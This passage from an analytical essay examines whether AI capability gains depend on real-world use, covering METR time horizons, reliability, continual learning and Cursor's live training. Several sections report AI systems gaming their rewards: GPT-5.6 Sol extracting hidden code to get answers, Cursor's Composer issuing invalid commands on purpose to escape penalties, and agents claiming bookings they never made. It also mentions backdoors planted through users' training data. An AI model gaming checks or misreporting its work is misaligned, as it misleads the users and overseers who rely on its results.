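Using a model as the judge instead of the program creates a similar problem. DeepSeek did not use such judges for R1-Zero's mathematics and programming because it had seen models learn to exploit them. For the final version of R1, it limited the use of a judge trained on human preferences to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second round, since longer training with it could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek said that reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable checker, such as writing, "remains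 an open challenge".

Even in programming, a checker may capture only part of what matters. Solutions that pass the same tests can differ greatly in how easy they are for other programmers to understand and maintain. Slow checks are also a problem. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on larger software projects because evaluating each attempt took too long, and R1 was hardly better at them than the company's previous model.

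Most valuable work is harder to check than mathematics. A manager deciding whom to hire may not find out for a year whether she chose well, and even then she won't know how the other candidates would have done. Laboratories can divide such work into smaller tasks that they can check, such as noticing a gap in someone's employment history. But a model could learn to do all of these tasks and still make bad hiring decisions. Similarly, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert expects models doing AI research to be good at improving a single measure, whereas the best researchers have to make many ideas work together.

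Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks laboratories won't need a checker for every kind of work. As in the strategy Cotra described, practice elsewhere would reduce the need for real-world data. He told Transformer that a model which quickly learned law, games and drug discovery would probably have acquired a general ability to learn. Tom Reed, formerly of the research group GovAI, doubts that this would save as much time as Davidson hopes. He thinks that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, developers would first need months of recordings, and their first attempt to learn from them would fail.

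## Do skills learned in training carry over to real work?

Davidson and Reed disagree about transfer, which is improvement on one kind of task from training on another. If practice on code, games and simulated offices carries over to ordinary work, a laboratory can build a capable worker without waiting for customers. If it doesn't, models may keep getting better at checkable tasks while improving much less at everything else.

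In their April 2025 conversation, Cotra and Narayanan agreed that the main thing to watch was how well skills transfer from training to real work. Four results would count against Narayanan's view: strong generalisation from games to open-ended tasks, convincing simulations, a real-world skill developed mostly in a laboratory (such as drafting a client's legal complaint), and a general assistant that people wanted to use.

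Outsiders don't know what a company trained its model on, so most of the evidence is indirect. It compares how models do on tidy test tasks with how they do on work that somebody needed done.

### Ninety-nine per cent, a hundred times

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the result. If the steps are independent, it gets all *n* right with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so it fails almost two times in three even though it can do every step. This is the simplest explanation of what Narayanan calls the capability-reliability gap.

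If the agent notices and repairs a share *d* of its errors before going on, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1% to 1% × (1 − *d*).

| Errors noticed and repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that catches nine in ten of its errors can take on a task ten times as long with the same chance of success. Cotra, who counts error correction as a capability, thinks reliability could arrive quickly because this one general skill could improve results on every long task at once.

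The table makes her case look a little stronger than it is, because it assumes that the agent never damages correct work while checking it and that every error can be undone. Some errors, such as sending an email by mistake, can't be.

The agent also has to recognise that something is wrong. Narayanan likes to play rock-paper-scissors with new models and let them go first, so he sees their move and always wins. When he asks why he is so good, the model may reply that he must be reading robot minds. It doesn't notice the problem because it hasn't grasped that players in a chat move in turn, not simultaneously. A newer model, o3-mini, realised that he was choosing moves to beat it but still got confused about the turns. Narayanan's intuition was that better reasoning wouldn't make up for poor understanding of context, though he said experimental evidence could change his mind.

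### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do self-contained software tasks, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which that predicted chance is 50%. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, and the model usually works several times faster than a person.

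Horizons are much shorter at 80% success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

Independent errors can't explain the size of this difference. A model that made fatal errors at a steady rate and had a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of almost four hours. The 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 is 70 minutes.

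The likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for a model. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of the tasks.

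Much of the apparent unreliability is therefore a consistent inability to do particular tasks. This partly supports Cotra, since it suggests that models lack specific capabilities and don't just make random mistakes. But customers often can't tell beforehand which tasks a model will always fail, so to them the product is unreliable.

An 80% success rate is still a low standard for high-stakes work. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives about 20 seconds, but there is too little data at that end to trust the figure much. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as the ones it publishes.

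### The tasks run out

The best models are now too capable for METR to measure well. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so it had few failures from which to estimate its limit. Its estimated time horizon is 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 61 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

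The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

Cheating then made the measurements less reliable. In June, METR (2026) calculated three 50% horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400) when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. In one task, METR reports, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, which is the kind of reward hacking that developers try to train out.

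Even a perfect measurement would be hard to extrapolate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with task length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some early progress on METR's chart may have come from crossing this easy range.

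But progress didn't slow afterwards. By Lee's figures, the leading model's time horizon rose from 40 minutes in December 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. Even if the true value for Opus 4.6 was only five hours, the horizon still doubled almost three times in 14 months.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, who had since joined METR, guessed that horizons on such tasks would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, but she doubted that her colleagues could create tasks long enough to check. METR published its latest attempt in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

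### Do the tests measure the wrong thing?

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time horizons are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. In METR's tasks, a program marks the result, nobody else is involved, resources are seldom scarce, and a single mistake rarely ruins everything. METR has said much the same, reporting that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

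The best check on this criticism comes from AI companies, which have begun to report how their agents do on assignments from their own staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for agents working alone on research tasks:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months on work that somebody wanted done, so Witkin's "almost nothing" is too strong. Useful work rose along with METR's scores, at least inside an AI company.

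But the gains look much smaller at higher reliability. If we fit a curve like METR's to OpenAI's two figures for each month, the task length at which agents succeed 50% of the time rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, while the length for 80% success rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This estimate is rough, because each curve is based on only two points and 80% is well outside their range, but it suggests that agents became able to do many longer tasks some of the time without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

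Naam reaches a similar conclusion from the companies' data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's results, he gets horizons 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than it would have under METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario.

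Part of the gap arises because the two measures are based on different people's working times. METR's contractors came to each task with no background, like new hires, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. A task that counts as two hours for METR might then count as 12 minutes at OpenAI. After a tenfold correction, horizons on real work would still be three or four times shorter than METR's. If they doubled every four months, they would close that gap within about eight months, but Naam's data suggest that they are doubling more slowly.

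OpenAI's figures may misstate the agents' progress because employees choose which tasks to give them. The Russian news site ixbt.com mentions OpenAI's warning about this in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Staff may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn what the agents are good at, and the figures would then exaggerate the progress.

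Success also varies widely between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run models for users. If skills carried over easily, we would expect a higher success rate on the coding tasks, because the models had practised programming more than almost anything else.

### Professional work and research

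Tests of professional work try to resemble real jobs more closely than METR's software tasks do. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored only 12% on their test, which covers finance, law, chip design and eight other fields. But they set out to build a test at the frontier of AI ability, and difficult tasks produce low scores. The figure doesn't mean that AI can do 12% of the work in those fields, and such scores can rise quickly, as they did on hard mathematics problems.

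Scores for repeated attempts are a better measure of reliability. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of financial analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always failed the other questions, to 92.5%, if it got each of those right four times out of five. An analyst who checks every answer would care about the average, but one who passes the numbers straight to a client would care more that the model got over a third of the questions wrong at least once.

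OpenAI also reports that the model gained 6.2 percentage points over its predecessor on GDPval v2, the company's own test of longer projects in consulting, finance and design. A gain of that size shows progress, but without the model's actual score we can't tell how much of its work a client would accept.

Research is a harder test of transfer, because someone has to decide what is worth trying. METR found that agents contributed little, even on a task with an exact score. Volunteers have competed since 2024 to train a small language model as fast as possible, and METR estimated that each further 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 of human work. It had six models try to beat a recent record, with up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. METR estimated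 that agents were better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The competition's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable, but many weren't very original. An automatic score evidently doesn't make a task easy for AI when progress depends on finding new ideas. Models released since then may do better, and METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain.

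### One long task, watched closely

Some tasks are too long and expensive to run hundreds of times. Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues have argued for "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give agents one long, realistic task and closely study what they do. AI companies already publish demonstrations of this kind. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92.

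The five looked for what Google had left out. The single prompt was many thousands of lines long. Google said that nobody had corrected the agents during the final run, but it didn't define what counted as human intervention or say how many runs came before. Students often write simple operating systems for their courses and publish the code, and Google didn't report checking whether the agents had copied any of it. Google also didn't release the agents' code or the full record of the run.

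A single success is weak evidence of reliability even when the experimenter reports everything. If the agents' true success rate were 5%, one attempt in twenty would still produce a working operating system. Unlike a success rate, an open-world evaluation can show how the agents reached their result, including whether they recovered from mistakes and where people had to help.

Narayanan and his colleagues wrote that Google's result adds to growing evidence that agents can make progress on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Cotra has a similar view of agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, work that might take people weeks or months. All of these projects had a clear specification, and programmers had done each of them before. They are good evidence that agents can work for long periods, but they don't show that an agent can figure out what a client wants from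 a vague request.

### How far have Narayanan's tests been met?

*Generalisation from games to open-ended tasks.* METR's November update provides some direct evidence on open-ended work. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it. The improvement could be transfer from coding and mathematics, or Anthropic could have trained Opus 5.5 on similar work. Newsroom America reports that Kapoor wasn't surprised that the models did poorly on open-ended tasks, and that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. These results are at most a partial success for the forecasters.

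A simulation is convincing if success in it predicts success in real work. Except in narrow fields, simulations don't yet meet this test. Performance on METR's tasks doesn't closely predict performance on OpenAI's assignments, and a model that can find the answer in hidden code is practising a skill that won't help it solve a real client's problem. AI isn't yet much help in building better simulations either. According to ixbt.com, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved creating environments for training and testing models.

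Research engineering comes closest to being a real-world skill that AI developed mostly in a laboratory. An agent that can monitor a training run has such a skill, and learned it without being used in hospitals or courts. But OpenAI developed its agents while staff and customers were using them, so it isn't clear how much the agents learned from training alone.

Law offers a more direct comparison with Narayanan's example. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed a test of legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The test is stricter than many, because an invented citation earns a zero. However, each assignment comes with a detailed brief, so somebody has already worked out what the client needs, which Narayanan's lawyer had to find out by talking to the client.

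OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol, its model for everyday work, outscored GPT-6 Astra on the company's test of challenging everyday tasks at about a seventh of the cost. Narayanan expected that cost wouldn't be a barrier to a general assistant for long, but he also wanted one that people could rely on, and a higher average score doesn't establish that. According to the joint statement in Asterisk, a human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight to Paris but won't book one to London by accident, whereas an AI agent might get lost on the website, fail to book anything and then claim to have done it.

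Narayanan had said that such an assistant would greatly change his assessment if it appeared in 2025 or 2026, and that period is almost over. *AI 2027* didn't expect the problem to be solved so soon. In the joint statement, its team thought developers would plausibly fix these failures within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected it to take much longer.

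## Does AI have to learn on the job?

Training could give a model every general skill it can and still not teach it how a particular firm works. A new employee also starts without this knowledge, but after six months she knows which clients expect a phone call and which of her manager's instructions not to take literally. A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so on its own it will be no better at the job after six months than on its first day. It lacks continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after its main training.

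Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, doubted that AI would transform the economy within a few years, mainly because he found that models couldn't learn on the job. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours or more trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips to post online and help write essays. These are short tasks that involve only language, yet he rated the models five out of ten at them and couldn't teach them to do better. If he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions improved, but only for that session. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves.

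Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone through written notes. One student tries to play, makes a mistake and leaves. The teacher writes down what went wrong for the next student, who has never played either. However good the notes become, nobody will play well on a first attempt. Patel guessed that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

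### How much of a job is written down?

Patel's second essay on the subject, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner where a biologist said she has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and developers could easily train a model to do it. Developers could do that, but they would have to train the model again for a laboratory that prepares its slides differently, and again for the biologist's next small task. Patel thinks people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each part of their job.

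Narayanan's claim that AI must now learn by doing starts from a similar observation. He also uses radiology to question whether a job is only a bundle of tasks. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but the profession is projected to grow for decades. Narayanan says that no known capability at which radiologists beat AI seems to explain this. That is some evidence that the job is more than a bundle of tasks, though licensing and liability could also explain the projected growth.

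In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) makes a stronger argument, which is that most kinds of work don't leave the record a model would need to learn from. Programmers leave behind the code itself, whereas negotiators and company founders leave behind descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Better data efficiency can't help if there is no relevant data. Some of the data can't exist until real products are available, because customers reveal what they want by choosing between them.

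Reed admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and "zero" seems too strong. Firms have emails, drafts, invoices and recorded meetings that show people doing the work. For many office jobs, a lack of permission to use these records may limit AI companies more than a lack of data.

Patel agrees with Narayanan that AI needs experience of particular workplaces, but he thinks missing capabilities are what slow adoption, and he calls slow diffusion an excuse for them. He argues that if models could learn as people do, firms would take them on faster than they hire people, because a model could read a company's messages in minutes and the company could copy a model it already trusted. He also cites the writer Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into an economy without waiting for it to reorganise. The survey evidence on medical secretaries counts somewhat against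 Patel's view, since privacy rules seem to keep them from using AI even for tasks it could help with.

### Five ways to keep a lesson

Suppose the biologist corrects a model on fifty slides. The simplest way to keep her corrections is to leave them in the context window, which holds everything the model can consider at once. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* puts the limit for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at about two million tokens, or 25 novels.

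She could instead have the model write notes for its next session. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarises long sessions so it can keep working. Patel found that it would often undo an improvement he had worked hard to find with the model, because the summary left out the reason for it. A third method, retrieval, stores the slides and her verdicts in a database. When a new slide arrives, software finds the most similar old ones and shows them to the model.

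None of these methods changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning does, by training the model further on her examples. A popular version called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes this cheap. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a grid of weights, *W*. If the grid has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two thin grids:

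*W* + *BA*

If *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as in a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The developer can keep a separate add-on for each customer and use the same base model for all of them.

The last method is to train the shared model on what happens in use and release the new version to everyone.

| Method | What lasts | Who benefits | What can go wrong |
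|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Nothing after the session | The person in the session | The window fills up |
| Written memory | The notes | Anyone whose sessions load them | The notes omit what nobody put into words |
| Retrieval | The stored examples | Anyone with access to the database | The search misses the relevant case |
| Fine-tuning for one customer | Changed behaviour, until the base model is replaced | That customer | A small add-on can't hold a large new skill |
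| Updating the shared model | A change to the model itself | Every user | Old skills disappear, or bad data affects everyone |

Training that changes a model's existing weights can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses old skills as it gains a new one. This happens because the same weights contribute to many skills. Training on slides, for example, changes the weights in whatever way reduces mistakes on slides, even if that makes the model worse at writing French. Researchers first saw forgetting in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it's worse in larger language models. Developers reduce forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new ones, or by freezing the base model, as LoRA does.

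Fine-tuning every weight for one customer also means running a separate copy of the model for them, which can waste computing power. AI companies use less computing power per answer when one copy serves many people at once. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs to write more than 2,400 answers at a time to make full use of its hardware. One person with a private copy might use over a hundred times more computing power per answer than with a shared copy. A bank with thousands of employees could keep its copy busy, but the biologist's laboratory probably couldn't.

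### Attempts to prevent forgetting

Google researchers have recently tried to combine stable knowledge with quick learning. Titans, published in December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a larger frozen model. The memory network adjusts its weights during use when it receives surprising input. Nested Learning, published in November 2025, has fast layers that respond to new information immediately and slow layers that stay stable.

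HOPE, a model built with Nested Learning, outperformed standard transformers on several benchmarks. But it had only 760 million to 1.3 billion parameters, while outside estimates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro are around a trillion. The tests measured how well HOPE retained information, not whether it could learn a new skill in a real workplace. Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that the method was enough for full continual learning. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that the method was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He added that the model still depended on people to supply prepared data, whereas a worker has to notice for herself what there is to learn.

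Other researchers are more hopeful. Rich Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has started a company to build agents that keep learning, so he has a stake in being right. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning stored in the weights may be closer than most people assume. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Patel still wrote about it that year as a future development, and the published results are too small-scale to show that Douglas was right. AI companies may have better results that they haven't published.

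### Cursor's two-hour rounds

The code-editor company Cursor has gone further than most in training models on live use. Its Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and offers to do it. The model runs whenever someone types or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day (Jain, 2025, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*).

The programmer's response provides the reward. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

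0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on how long the suggestion is and whether it leads to others.

Cursor then trains the model on these rewards, much as laboratories do before release. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh responses. This took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day, each using roughly 25 to 33 million requests. Cursor can release untested suggestions this often because a bad one distracts a programmer only for a moment.

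The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In total, they accepted only about 1% more suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Nearly all of the gain in acceptance rate came from leaving out suggestions that they would have rejected. This made the product better, but it's mostly evidence that the model learned when not to make a suggestion.

By March 2026, Cursor was using the method on Composer, a model that edits code on request. Composer could already program before it learned from Cursor's users. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* explains that the company started from an open-source model, trained it further and then specialised it on real usage. For each update, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and runs a set of tests to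 check that it hasn't become worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, compare the updated model with the earlier one in a live trial. The updated model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent it 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and it responded 10.3% faster. These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't give the underlying rates or the number of users in the trial. If the figures are right, live training modestly improved a model that was already useful.

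Jackson and colleagues say that simulated programming environments work very well, but that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. As an example of what a simulation can miss, Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. Whether a programmer keeps an AI's edit is a better test of what she wanted, though she may keep a bad edit because she hasn't noticed the fault.

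Live training also gave Composer new ways to cheat. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty for failing. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

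### Why a hospital can't copy Cursor

Cursor receives so many responses that it can detect very small improvements. Suppose a developer wants to tell whether a new version is right 51% of the time instead of 50%. For 95% confidence, and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, it needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.01² ≈ 39,000

independent outcomes from each version, or 78,000 in all. If one in a hundred of Tab's requests led to a suggestion that someone accepted or rejected, Cursor would have enough in half an hour. A hospital that made 100 relevant decisions a day would need over two years.

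The hospital's feedback is also slow and often unclear. A patient may recover despite a wrong diagnosis, or may go to another hospital. Even in programming, Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, though each response should be more informative because the user will judge finished work.

AI suppliers may also lack permission to train on the data. Business customers often insist on contracts that stop a supplier from training on their work, partly because a shared model might reveal their secrets to a rival. Privacy law can also be harder to satisfy when what a model learns is stored in its weights. A hospital can delete a patient's record from a database, but developers have no reliable way to remove what a model learned from that record.

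Patel expects AI companies to use both rewards and threats to get permission to train on customers' sessions. They might give discounts to firms that agree, especially for difficult and valuable work, and withhold the best models from firms that refuse. Besides secrecy, customers would have another reason to resist. A firm that changed suppliers would lose a model with months of experience, so its supplier could raise prices. Reed thinks organisations with records of real work have more bargaining power than they realise. All this is prediction, but it suggests that how much data AI companies get will depend on bargaining as well as on how many people use AI.

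Users might also teach a model false lessons. Transformer points out that if a model updated itself after every comment, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. Patel asks how a developer would stop someone from planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave for everybody. Cursor's users have little reason to mislead it because they want working code, but loan applicants would have a much stronger reason to mislead a model that learned from their applications.

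### When many copies learn together

The need to learn on the job could slow progress, but it could also make progress very fast, because copies of a model can share what they learn in a way that people can't. Patel imagines specialised agents working all over the economy and sending what they learn to a central model, which combines it and passes it on. One model would in effect learn every job at once. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could lead to superintelligence without any further improvement in algorithms.

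In the hospital example, pooling results could cut the time needed to collect 78,000 outcomes from two years to eight days if 100 hospitals each made 100 relevant decisions a day. If only a tenth of the other hospitals' cases were relevant, it would take about ten weeks.

If AI had to learn mainly on the job, adoption would directly affect how fast capability grew. Digital work would benefit first, since it has many users and quick results. The company with the best model would attract more use and learn more from it. It would also have a reason to release new models sooner. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it to the public until June. He thinks a company that learned mainly from deployment could hardly accept that four-month delay.

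Patel has become more convinced that learning on the job would favour the leading developer. In December 2025, he expected rivals to copy each advance quickly, as before, and thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. In his 2026 predictions, he expects the advantage of being ahead to grow and customers to find it harder to leave. He admits that combining many separately trained copies may be harder than updating one customer's copy, but he expects developers to solve that eventually.

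His own example of the macrophages suggests a limit to pooling. If the biologist's knowledge is valuable because it applies only to her laboratory's slides, it will be of little use to another laboratory. Pooling helps most with skills that workplaces share, and those are also the easiest for a developer to teach before release. The exception would be the skill of learning a new workplace quickly, which a model might acquire by working in many of them, even if it retained none of their private information.

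If contracts or technical problems keep the lessons within each firm, each firm's model could still improve for that firm. But the next shared model would start without those lessons, and Narayanan's speed limit would apply to any skill that developers couldn't teach another way.

### Could laboratories manage without outside users?

One of the *AI 2027* authors replied to Patel in the comments on his June essay, giving even odds of flexible continual learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel, and calling this their only serious disagreement. The author expected AI to program better than the best people by then and to speed up research on algorithms, including ways of learning on the job. This argument assumes that faster coding makes research much faster, but it allows that models may still need experience of real work. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the company adds a training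 run every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of data from real jobs. Cursor already updates a model more often, every five hours, though that model is much more specialised.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt also replied. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing whether something went well and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. He thinks AI learns less than people do from each experience and judges its own work less reliably, but that both weaknesses are measurable and improving. He expects developers to make up for poor data efficiency with more computing power, practice environments and data from many copies of the AI, and he thinks AI could automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people.

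AI models still need far more data than people do to learn. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, whereas developers train the best models on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls this close to a millionfold difference, which fits the top of that range, but at 10 trillion tokens it would be 50,000-fold. The comparison gives a rough idea of how much models would have to improve to match people. It leaves out what people see and touch without words, and a model learns about far more subjects than any one person does.

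Patel doubts that an automated researcher could discover how to build a child's ability to learn if it lacked that ability itself. He also argues that AI companies don't behave as if they expect humanlike learning soon, since they spend heavily on teaching models skills, such as using Excel, that a humanlike learner would pick up by itself. But a company that expected a breakthrough in 2028 would still want to sell a model that can use Excel now, so its spending is weak evidence of what it expects.

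Reed objects that researchers can't tell whether a learning method works without trying it on a wide range of real problems. That seems right for a general learner, but an AI company has many real problems of its own. Its staff write software, run experiments, hire people and negotiate contracts, and a model could learn from all of it, which is the route Cotra worries about. This work would give the model little experience of surgery or farming. But if it made the model a much more efficient learner, the model might need only a few weeks in one willing hospital to learn surgery.

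## Is software an exception to slow adoption?

Cursor can train its models on live use because so many programmers already work in its editor. Software is the forecasters' best example of a field where institutions have done little to slow AI. In 2025, the AI Futures Project cited a survey in which 62% of programmers used AI to help them code. It also cited Cursor's claim of a million daily users and a statement by Microsoft's chief executive that AI wrote 30% of the company's code. The project predicted that these numbers would never be so low again.

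### Why programmers didn't have to wait

Programmers don't need a licence, so they can try an AI tool without risking their right to practise. The work is already digital, and a model can read and change code without cameras, robots or a new system of records. Mistakes usually do little harm, because programmers save their work as "commits", sets of changes that they can undo, and propose those changes to colleagues in a "pull request" before adding them to the main code. They catch many errors even earlier by running tests that check whether the code still behaves as it should. The people who build AI models also write software themselves, so they notice quickly when a model is bad at it and benefit directly when it improves.

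Some software lacks these advantages. A bug in a program that controls a radiotherapy machine can do as much harm as a doctor's mistake, and reverting a commit doesn't recover customer data that has already leaked. Programmers make a similar distinction. ITmedia's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」 Stack Overflow調査が映す“定番回帰”とAIとの距離感* (2026) covers the latest survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Nearly half of respondents trust AI when they can check its work, but only 6.6% trust it with important decisions. They seem to have adopted AI quickly because its work is easy to check, not because they find it especially reliable.

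### How much do programmers use AI?

The forecasters' 62% comes from Stack Overflow's 2024 survey. In the next survey, Stack Overflow (2025), daily, weekly and occasional users add up to 78.5%. In 2026, 17.2% of respondents used no AI tools, according to TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*, so about 83% used some. The last increase may not be real, because Stack Overflow changed its question that year, as Our World in Data explains.

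Use of agents has grown faster. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents used them at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. JetBrains (2026), a company that makes programming tools, found that 68% of respondents used coding agents daily between May and July, and 90% used them at least weekly. The surveys reached different people, so the figure for all programmers could be well below JetBrains's.

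Programmers also spend much more time each day using AI than most workers do. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) reports that 31% of Stack Overflow's daily AI users spend at least four hours a day with the tools. In 2024, most Americans who used AI at work spent no more than an hour a day on it.

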